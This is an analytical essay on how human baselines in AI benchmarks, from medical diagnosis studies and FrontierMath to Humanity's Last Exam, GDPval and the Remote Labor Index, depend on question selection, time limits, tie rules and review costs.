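As an extreme example, suppose that a symptom is caused by something harmless in 98 of 100 patients and by a rare disease in the other two, and that the journal publishes only the rare cases. A doctor who always assumes the harmless cause would be right 98% of the time in the clinic and 0% of the time on the published cases, while a program that always names the rare disease would be right 2% of the time in the clinic and 100% of the time on the published cases. Real doctors and MAI-DxO are far better than the two in this example, but a lead on published cases could still shrink or reverse with ordinary patients.

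### Generalists on specialists' cases

Nori and colleagues recruited generalists because the cases cover so many fields that no single doctor could master them all. They point out that a primary care doctor would normally refer a patient with a suspected cancer to an oncologist, who would order the advanced tests. They also ask whether AI systems should be compared with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams.

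Using generalists is easy to defend if each case goes to one doctor. An oncologist would do better on the cancer cases but perhaps worse on the rest, so 21 specialists with randomly assigned cases might not have scored much higher. Matching each case to the right kind of specialist would raise the human score, but it would give the doctors a large hint about the diagnosis. A fairer test might let a generalist start each case and refer it to a specialist when necessary.

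Doctors working together can do much better than 20%. Someone had to reach the correct diagnosis before the journal could publish it, so the hospital teams' own success rate is close to 100%. But those teams had the real patient and much more time, so comparing MAI-DxO with them would be as unfair to the system as the 20% baseline is to doctors. The result supports the claim that MAI-DxO beats a generalist working alone on these cases. The paper's abstract says "generalist physicians", but its introduction says that the system surpasses "experienced physicians" by a factor of four, which is easier to misread.

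### What looking things up adds

The physicians in Microsoft's study could not use search engines, language models or other outside resources. Nori and colleagues explain that a search could have turned up the answers, since the original articles are online, and that some search engines now add AI-written summaries. They also wanted to measure what the physicians could do by themselves, though they acknowledge that doctors in practice consult colleagues, textbooks and online tools.

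The risk that physicians would find the published answer is a good reason to restrict web searches, but not to ban textbooks. The physicians also had an incentive to hurry, because the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They had no time limit and spent an average of 12 minutes on each case.

A Google study gives some idea of how much the ban mattered. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested a medical language model called AMIE on 302 cases from the same NEJM series. Two of the 20 clinicians read each case, and each listed possible diagnoses without help. Then one revised their list using search engines and standard medical references, while the other could also use AMIE.

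| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE's top-ten accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of unaided clinicians, 15 points higher than that of clinicians with search, and 7 points higher than that of clinicians who could consult AMIE itself. All three comparisons used the same cases and the same AI system.

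The table slightly exaggerates the effect of search because the clinicians in the search group started from a higher score. Their unaided lists included the correct diagnosis in 36.1% of cases, compared with about 31% for the AMIE group. Clinicians using search gained 37 correct diagnoses and lost 12, a net gain of 8 points, while those using AMIE gained 73 and lost 11, or about 21 points. Search therefore removed about a third of AMIE's lead, in about seven minutes per case.

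The clinicians in the search group still missed more than half of the diagnoses, so they can't have found the original articles very often. That weakens the case for a complete ban on searching, although AI summaries may have made leaks more likely since then.

The ban explains little of MAI-DxO's lead. With search, physicians in the Google study ranked the correct diagnosis first roughly 50% more often, a gain of about 8 percentage points. A similar gain would have raised the accuracy of Microsoft's physicians to between 28% and 30%, and MAI-DxO would still have been almost three times as accurate.

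Physicians who use an AI system don't necessarily score as well as the system does alone. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on six unpublished cases, in which physicians scored a median of 74% with ordinary resources and 76% with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A "physician with AI" baseline therefore depends partly on how well physicians use the tool.

### Emergency patients

The AI lead shrinks when nobody has picked the patients for difficulty. Some of the best evidence comes from an emergency department in Boston, where Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 76 patients. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), explains that the researchers drew patients at random from a two-week period. Two internal medicine physicians and o1 each read the same records and listed up to five possible diagnoses.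 Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

| Records up to | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment by a nurse on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

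o1 led the two physicians' average by 14 points at the first stage, 15 at the second and 7 at the third. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. At admission, o1 beat the better physician by two patients.

The model's lead over physicians is much larger on published cases than on ordinary emergency patients. An early version of o1 listed the correct diagnosis in 78% of 143 NEJM cases. On cases from the same series, the clinicians in Google's study did so 34% of the time without help and 44% with search, which implies a lead of 34 to 45 points. This comparison is rough, because the cases, the graders and the permitted length of the lists differed. But it suggests that the lead is smaller on emergency patients mainly because physicians do much better on them, while the model does about equally well on both.

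All the patients were ill enough to be admitted to the hospital, so the sample leaves out those whom the emergency doctors sent home. Records from the later stages included the treating doctors' reasoning, and the admission notes included their assessment and plan. This information helped both AI and the physicians being tested score higher at admission, which probably narrowed the gap between them.

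Two physicians are also a very small reference group. Their scores differed by 5 to 9 points, and neither was a specialist in emergency medicine. The doctors who treated the patients didn't get a score. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, thought the press release's claim about "emergency room decisions" was too optimistic, because o1 had only given second opinions from written records. The researchers similarly note that emergency doctors are often more concerned with how urgent a case is and where the patient should go than with the exact diagnosis. They dropped "superhuman" from the title of the published version.

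A Chinese hospital study, *Performance evaluation of large language models*, found that AI led doctors by a similar margin on 154 emergency patients with common acute illnesses in the first months of 2025. Fifteen junior emergency doctors got 77.5% of the main diagnoses right, compared with 86% for ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. More senior doctors would presumably have been closer to the models.

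These models are old, and newer ones would probably score higher. But physicians already get three-quarters of the diagnoses right, so no model could lead them by 64 points.

### Patients in ordinary clinics

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of the AI system AMIE in primary care. AMIE interviewed patients by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Physicians then rated the diagnoses and plans made by AMIE and by the clinicians who saw the same 98 patients, without knowing the source of each. There was no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the physicians rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

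The conditions favored the clinicians, so this result doesn't show that easier cases alone removed the AI's lead. The clinicians could examine the patient, and they received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses beforehand, although 16 of the 60 who answered a survey said they hadn't had a chance to read them. No diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so the answer key often depended on the treating clinicians' judgment.

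The study also accepted only patients with a single complaint, good enough English and a computer, and it excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health problems. The participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis for 90% of participants, but that figure may not apply to everyone who visits the clinic.

Trials in live care instead test whether clinicians do better with an AI system than without one. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, a tool based on GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without the tool, a total of 39,849. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with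 the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

A randomized trial in the same network measured whether treatment failed within 14 days. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports failure rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Reviewers again rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group.

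This may be partly because clinicians often ignored the advice. Experts judged about 92% of a sample of 1,000 serious warnings to be fully or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about 20%. The trial measured the combined effect of the tool and its users, so it can't show how well the model by itself would have diagnosed the patients.

Feedback from a language model can improve health workers' notes without clearly improving care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results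 were mixed, as the feedback led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more anemia and urinary infection tests that did.

The physicians on site knew things about the patients that the health workers had missed or left out of their notes. Neither a person nor a language model can detect such omissions by reading the notes. The same limit applies to the emergency study in Boston, where o1 and the two physicians worked entirely from what other people had written.

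## Questions chosen for the expert or against the model

The physicians MAI-DxO beat were generalists working on cases from many specialties. A test designer can avoid this problem by giving each expert questions from their own field. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a 2025 set of questions on laboratory troubleshooting, did this, and it is the source of the claim that OpenAI's o3 outperforms 94% of domain experts. Other designers look for questions that AI models get wrong. Either choice can determine whether the experts or the models score higher.

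### Each expert's own questions

VCT compared the model with each expert on the questions that the expert had answered. If expert $j$ scores $h_j$ and the model scores $m_j$ on the same questions, the share of the $J$ experts whom the model outperforms is

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}[m_j>h_j]$$

where the term after the sum is 1 if the model scored higher and 0 if it didn't. The 94% is therefore the share of one-to-one contests that the model won. It isn't a percentile rank on a common exam, because the experts answered different questions.

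Comparing the model with each expert on the same questions matters when some lists of questions are harder than others. Suppose one expert scores 20% on a hard list, another scores 60% on an easy list, and the model averages 45% over both. That average is above the first expert's score and below the second's. But the model might have scored 15% on the hard list and 75% on the easy one, so that it did worse than the first expert and better than the second on the questions they shared.

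Choosing questions from each expert's speciality favors the experts, most of whom would presumably do worse on a general virology exam. The 94% figure is therefore harder to dismiss than MAI-DxO's lead over generalists.

Scores on short personal lists depend heavily on luck, though. Suppose the model's true success rate is 40% and every expert's is 20%. With five questions per expert, the model would outscore only about 64% of them, and the rest would tie with it or beat it. With ten questions it would outscore 78%, and with forty about 97%. The share of experts it beats therefore depends on list length as well as ability, and in this example short lists make the model look worse than it is.

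The uncertainty in a figure of 94% also depends on the number of experts. A group needs at least 16 people to produce a figure that rounds to 94%. For 15 wins out of 16, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 99%, and for 94 out of 100 it runs from 88% to 97%.

Pairing also can't correct for a time limit. An expert who runs out of time counts as failing a problem, even if they could have solved it in an afternoon at the library. This lowers experts' scores on every list while the model's scores stay the same, so the model beats a larger share of them.

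The developers of Beam, a newer model, used only the 107 of 279 VCT questions that don't need images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the experts' average accuracy on these questions as 21.1%, so a model could beat nearly all of these experts and still get most questions wrong. Beam's developers rightly limit their claim to the text questions, which make up only 38% of the test. But a group average doesn't compare the model with each expert on the same questions, so a lead over 21.1% can't be converted into a share of experts beaten.

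### Eight teams and 23 problems

Epoch AI also chose questions to suit the people taking its test. In early 2025, its FrontierMath benchmark contained 300 problems, ranging from upper-undergraduate problems to ones that challenge Fields Medalists. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about forty strong mathematicians, from undergraduates with excellent competition records to people with PhDs, formed eight teams at MIT. The teams had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI.

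Language models have been trained on text about every field in the benchmark, but no mathematician knows them all. Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning, so it picked seven general problems that a good undergraduate could attempt and 16 advanced ones in the participants' fields. This selection is legitimate for a claim about reasoning. Epoch AI thought that models were very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark if breadth of knowledge was counted too.

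The AI system was OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting:

| Result | Problems solved, of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| At least one team | 8 | 35% |

The model beat the average team by less than one problem, but every problem it solved was also solved by at least one of the eight teams. Whether it did better or worse than people depends on which human baseline is used.

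The average is somewhat unfair to the teams, because none of them had specialists in all four advanced fields. Crediting people with every problem that any team solved corrects for this, but it also gives them up to eight attempts while the model gets one. If each team had an independent 19% chance on every problem, at least one team would be expected to solve

$$1-(1-0.19)^8 \approx 81\%$$

of them, although no team would be any better than before. The real figure was much lower because the teams mostly solved the same problems. An average of 19% over eight teams comes to about 35 correct solutions, spread over only eight problems, so each of those problems fell to more than four teams on average. Epoch AI put the fair figure for these 23 problems between 20% and 30%, which seems reasonable.

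Models also score higher when their attempts are pooled. On Tier 4, a later and harder set of FrontierMath problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in each of two runs and 17% across both runs combined, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025, 57% of FrontierMath problems had been solved at least once by some model. That 57% is the closest counterpart to the human "at least one team" score, but it pools far more attempts.

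Lack of time probably limited the teams most. They had less than 12 minutes per problem, though members could split up the work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

### From the 23 problems to the full benchmark

The competition had a larger share of hard problems than the full benchmark, so Epoch AI also estimated what people would score on the full mix. It divides the problems into three tiers, roughly undergraduate, graduate and research level. The estimate takes the score $s_t$ in each tier and weights it by that tier's share $w_t$ of the full benchmark:

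$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{3} w_t\,s_t$$

Epoch AI published the totals and the weights. Only one set of whole numbers fits them:

| Tier | Problems in the competition | Weight in the competition | Weight in the full benchmark | Solved by at least one team | Solved by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 17% | 20% | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 13% | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 70% | 40% | 2 | 2 |

For the problems that at least one team solved, the reweighted score is

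$$0.2\times\tfrac{4}{4}+0.4\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.4\times\tfrac{2}{16}\approx 52\%$$

and for o4-mini it is

$$0.2\times\tfrac{1}{4}+0.4\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.4\times\tfrac{2}{16}\approx 37\%$$

The same method raises the average team's score from 19% to about 30%. Epoch AI concluded that the most informative human baseline for FrontierMath was between 30% and 50%.

Epoch AI had also run the model on the full benchmark, so this method can be checked against a real score. The model scored 19%, about half of the 37% that reweighting predicts. Epoch AI suspects that the easier problems in the competition were easy even for their tiers. Chance could also explain much of the gap. Three Tier 2 problems carry 40% of the weight, so each is worth 13 points, and the standard error of the 37% is about 12 points.

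If reweighting exaggerates the human scores in the same proportion, the average team would get about 15% on the full benchmark and the combined teams about 27%. This correction is crude, but it suggests that 30% to 50% was too high for teams working under these conditions.

The larger danger is comparing a reweighted score with an actual one. On the same 23 problems, o4-mini scored slightly higher than the average team, and it stays ahead if both scores are reweighted (37% to 30%). But someone who compared the teams' reweighted 30% with the model's actual 19% would conclude that the model was far behind. Epoch AI published all of these figures and warned that it wasn't sure the adjustment was any good.

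In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If the competition's 23 problems were typical, about ten of them contained errors. The answer key may have been wrong for a few of the 15 problems that no team solved, which would have lowered both the human and model scores.

Models are now far beyond the 2025 baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4. The human teams never attempted Tier 4, so there is no human score for comparison, but a model at that level would presumably solve nearly all of the competition's 23 problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to some of the problems, including 28 of the 48 private ones in the first version of Tier 4. If the 98% covers the whole tier, the model must also have solved nearly all the problems that Epoch AI had held back, so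 OpenAI's access can't account for the score.

### Questions that a model got wrong

A designer can also pick questions because a model failed them. AlphaGeometry's formal language had the opposite effect, because it excluded problems the program would have failed.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 easy questions correctly every time and each of the other 100 correctly half the time, so it scores 95%. A test designer gives the model each question four times and keeps those it gets wrong at least once. About 94 questions remain, all from the 100 it sometimes misses, and the model scores 50% on them. A second model also scores 95% on the original set but makes its errors on a different 100 questions, so it gets full marks on the new test. A person who gets 95% of any kind of question right still scores about 95%.

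Some of the failures used for selection are bad luck. Suppose instead that a model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly. The same filter keeps about 19% of the questions, and only 73% of the model's answers to those were right during selection. If the model tries them again, its expected score is 95%. Rerunning the models after choosing the questions removes this effect, but it doesn't remove any drop in score caused by a real weakness on those questions.

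Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge released in early 2025, used a strict version of this filter. The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"* reports that the organizers tried 70,000 questions on leading models and found 13,000 that were too difficult for them. After human review, the exam had 3,000 questions (now 2,500), and even the best models failed about 90% of them. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) attributes the low first scores to this process. Those scores are weak evidence of how models would have done on the original 70,000 questions, most of which at least one model could apparently answer.

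Later models scored much higher. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3% in January 2026, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), and LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7%. Part of the early rise would have happened without any progress, because nobody had removed the questions that the new models could answer. But a new model no better than the old ones would probably still have failed most questions this hard, so most of the rise to 64.7% must reflect real progress.

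### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers released a test of simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions and tried each one four times on five models: two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense or perception, and surprising for a leading model to fail.

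This filter is much milder than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. Five models answer each question four times, and one error among the 20 answers is enough for the question to pass this part of the filter. Even if every model had a 99% chance of answering correctly on each try, the question would pass about 18% of the time. Many of the errors may also have come from the weaker models on the panel, which included the small, cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

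Kelly and colleagues then built 136 families, each with one of the selected questions and three variations on it, for a total of 544 questions. They tested 18 models, and the five best got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. On a stricter measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

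In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both measures. It got 97.8% of individual answers right and scored 92.4% on the strict measure, which requires all 16 answers in a question family to be right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7% on the strict measure, and the weakest model got 18.6%. If Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time, so its failures must be concentrated in a few families, and it is close to perfect on the rest.

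The panel consisted of older models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and included none of the models that Faisal names among the leaders. The more a new model's failures differ from those of its predecessors, the less the filter affects it. The filter still has some effect, because models from the same company tend to share training data and methods, and most current models still have trouble seeing similar things. The panel may also have helped OpenAI slightly. Only one of the five models was OpenAI's, so fewer questions are likely to target weaknesses that its newer models inherited.

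Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters also had to answer each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. This rule kept the human score on every question at 75% or higher, so the average is probably higher than people would score on simple questions chosen without it.

Even so, the best models beat the raters on a single try, by about 97% to 91%. The comparison is rough, because the raters' score covers only the original questions while the models' also covers the variations, but both kinds of selection put the models at a disadvantage, which makes their lead more convincing. The models' 85.8% requires 16 correct answers in a row, so it is not comparable with the raters' 90.8%. A person who was right 90.8% of the time, with errors at random, would get 16 in a row about one time in five.

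The selection also limits what the errors show about models in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but 58% of the questions include an image. Models therefore made errors roughly twice as often on image questions as on text questions, a smaller difference than the 73% suggests. Because the researchers looked for failures, the error rates don't measure how often a model gets an ordinary simple question wrong.

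Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam private to limit contamination. It is also running a public contest until December 15 for everyday questions that today's models get wrong, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). If the winning questions go into a new version of the exam, the current leading models could score lower without having changed, because those questions were selected against them.

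## Selected work tasks and different time budgets

An exam question takes minutes, but professional work often takes hours or days. People and AI systems may progress at different speeds on long tasks, so the result of a comparison can depend on the time limit.

In RE-Bench (2024), METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, gave human experts and AI agents the same research-engineering tasks under several time budgets. The agents scored higher at two hours, and the humans scored higher at longer budgets.

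### Two hours or eight

METR combined an agent's repeated short runs and compared the result with longer human work. Under such a rule, a lead can reverse. Suppose a task has a maximum score of 100. An agent's two-hour run scores 40 half the time and 0 the other half, and longer runs do no better. A person scores 10 after two hours and 70 after eight.

With two hours each, the agent averages 20 points and the human expert averages 10. With eight hours, the agent can make four runs and keep the best. At least one of the four succeeds 94% of the time, which raises the agent's average to 37.5, but the expert now averages 70. Even a hundred runs would not raise the agent's score above 40, the score of a successful run. The agent is therefore "better than an expert" at two hours but not at eight, so the claim means little without the time budget.

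An eight-hour budget could mean total working time or elapsed time, because an agent can make four two-hour runs at once on four machines. Picking the best run is much harder for a legal memo than for work that a computer can score.

RE-Bench tested agents from 2024, so its finding that people overtake agents when both have more time may not hold for current ones. Claude Opus 5.5 beat experts on most of its scientific coding tasks with up to 12 hours for each, so a long budget no longer guarantees that people win. But it was compared with solutions the experts had already finished, so those wins don't show how the lead would change if both sides had more time.

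### How OpenAI built GDPval

Another approach is to compare finished work, however long each side took. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, covers occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those that are mostly digital. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, as digital.

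The filter gave 44 occupations, in sectors that include healthcare. It is reasonable for a benchmark of computer-based work, but it leaves out most manual jobs. The professionals who wrote the tasks had worked for employers such as Massachusetts General Hospital and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis.

Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, report or slide deck. Professionals with at least four years' experience in the occupation, and 14 on average, based the request and the product on their own work. Unlike the physicians whom MAI-DxO beat, they presumably had their usual tools and reference materials when they did the original work.

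The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks, but the main results cover a subset of 220, five for each occupation. Other professionals from the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabeled products. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task for each model.

The graders could sometimes guess which product came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a single verdict is fairly noisy.

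The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work that graders rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. (The paper also describes this as "just over half the tasks", which doesn't match its own figure.)

### Wins, ties and losses

The headline rate counts a tie as a success for the model. Suppose graders make 100 comparisons and prefer the model's work in 40, the professional's in 45, and neither in 15. The same votes give four different scores:

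| Rule | Model | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 40% | 45% |
| Wins or ties | 55% | 60% |
| Ties split equally | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Ties left out | 47% | 53% |

The professional is ahead under every rule. But someone who sees only that the model "matches or beats professionals 55% of the time" would probably think the model was ahead. The mistake is to treat 50% as the break-even point. If the two sides are equally good and a share $t$ of comparisons are ties, each side's rate of wins or ties is

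$$\frac{1-t}{2}+t=\frac{1+t}{2}$$

With 15% ties, the break-even point is therefore 57.5%.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives enough detail to do this calculation for real models. The rows for ties and losses follow from the published rates:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Losses | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% |
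| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Score with no ties allowed | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

OpenAI called GPT-5.2 Thinking its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". That seems right on these tasks. The model won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons with professionals, well above the 60.6% at which wins and losses would be equal, given that 21.1% were ties. But it won outright in only 49.8% of the comparisons.

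The tie rule matters even more for the improvement over GPT-5. The headline rate of wins or ties rose by 32 points, but clear wins rose by only 14. The other 18 points came from ties, which rose from 3% of comparisons to 21%, perhaps because the graders found it harder to choose between two good products. Losing much less often is real progress, but the headline rate makes the increase in wins look larger than it was.

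Epoch AI's chart of GDPval results shows wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. Companies tend to put wins plus ties first, which is the higher number. The main table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives only wins plus ties, with GPT-5.5 at 84.9%, GPT-5.4 at 83.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%.

Those scores date from April 2026, and newer models would probably do better. The number of ties is not available, but GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1% of comparisons, so it won more than it lost unless ties made up about 70% or more of the total. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is much less certain, because sampling error alone could be up to 2.4 points for each model if the test used the same 220 tasks.

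### Is a win rate a percentile?

A model that wins 70% of comparisons with professionals isn't necessarily at the 70th percentile of the profession. If 70% of professionals always do worse work than the model and the other 30% always do better, the model is at the 70th percentile. But if all professionals are equally good and the quality of their work varies from task to task, the model could win 70% of the time against each of them, which would put its average performance above everyone's.

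The win rate is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need several professionals to do each task and each professional to do many tasks, but GDPval has one professional's work per task.

The professionals were also a select group. OpenAI required a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility, as well as an interview and a quiz, so a model's win rate against ordinary members of the profession might be higher. With five tasks per occupation, a result for lawyers or nurses depends heavily on which five were in the set.

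### The cost of checking the work

For an employer, comparing AI and professionals on cost may be more useful than comparing them over equal time. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 produced its GDPval work at more than 11 times the speed of professionals and less than 1% of the cost. Those figures exclude the time and money needed to check the work and to redo it if it isn't good enough.

Patwardhan and colleagues had already worked out what this does to the savings. Let $H$ be the time a professional needs for the task, $M$ the model's time, $R$ the time needed to review its work, and $w$ the chance that the work is good enough. If the professional tries the model once and does the task from scratch when the result falls short, the expected time is

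$$T=M+R+(1-w)H$$

On the 220 tasks, professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task and reviewers took 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional if nobody checked its work, but 1.12 times as fast when the time for review and repairs was included. Including review and repairs also reduced its cost advantage from 474 times to 1.18 times. Using the older GPT-4o wasted time, because its work was rarely good enough to make up for the time spent reviewing it.

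The same formula gives a rough estimate for GPT-5.2. At 11 times human speed, it would need about 37 minutes per task. Review adds 109 minutes, and a 29.1% chance of having to spend another 404 minutes brings the expected total to about 264. This reduces the speedup from 11 times to about 1.5. Even if every product were good enough, the speedup would be only 2.8 times, because most of the remaining time goes on review.

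The formula probably overstates how much repair is needed, because it assumes that a professional starts again whenever the model's work loses. A losing product can still be usable. When other experts looked at the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work "acceptable but subpar". Reviewers may also get faster with practice, and an employer would often check a person's work too.

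However, the formula ignores the harm that serious mistakes can do. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing products as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. One such mistake could outweigh the time saved on many other tasks.

### What a well-specified task leaves out

The strongest objection to GDPval as a measure of jobs is that someone has already done part of the work by explaining what to produce and attaching the necessary files. A lawyer with a real client often has to find out what the problem is, which documents exist and what the client will accept.

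Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that the tasks are "precisely-specified and one-shot", and that in real life it often takes effort to work out the full context. They also list work that the benchmark excludes, including tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software, personal data or communication between people. OpenAI's announcements for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both keep the qualification "well-specified".

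Patwardhan and colleagues also tested how much context matters. They shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, on average, by leaving out details such as where to find data in the files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. People might also do worse with these requests, but the experiment included no new human work, so it doesn't show whether the gap between GPT-5 and people would grow.

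In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and similar benchmarks to come with real usefulness, but they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do the whole job. That seems right, since a professional who spends half the week on tasks like these and half in meetings with clients could get a lot of help from a model that wins every comparison and still be needed for the meetings.

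### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses longer pieces of work, and current models do far worse on it. It collects complete projects that freelancers had done, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and product designs. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Mazeika and colleagues were also strict in selecting projects. Of the 64 categories of work on the freelance website Upwork, they dropped those that need physical labor, a long wait for results, or checks that their web platform couldn't handle. They also excluded projects that require contact with a client or work in a team. The final 240 projects cover 23 of the categories.

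Human evaluators compare the AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, counting ties as successes, like GDPval's headline rate. The freelancer's work passes by definition, because the researchers selected it as a successful example. A second freelancer given the same brief might well fail some of the projects, so an automation rate of 16% doesn't mean 84% of freelancers are better.

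In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results from July 2026:

| Model | Automation rate | Budget per project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 |

Some of the increase since 2025 may come from better test conditions. The original test had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. Fable 5's larger budget was meant to offset its higher prices, but it makes the model's results slightly less comparable with those of the other two.

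Fable 5's score also changed with coverage. Its first published rate was 16.1%, based on 218 of the 240 projects, because American export controls had interrupted the test. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a rate of 14.6% if all 22 missing projects are counted as failures. The current rate on the full set is 15.8%, so the missing projects made little difference, and Fable 5 would have ranked first with or without them.

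GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals in 85% of comparisons on GDPval but completes 6% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. GDPval includes many documents and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of design, video and 3D modeling, where agents often can't check their own work properly. The pass standard also differs, since GDPval's graders can prefer a model's product to a professional's even if neither is ready for a client.

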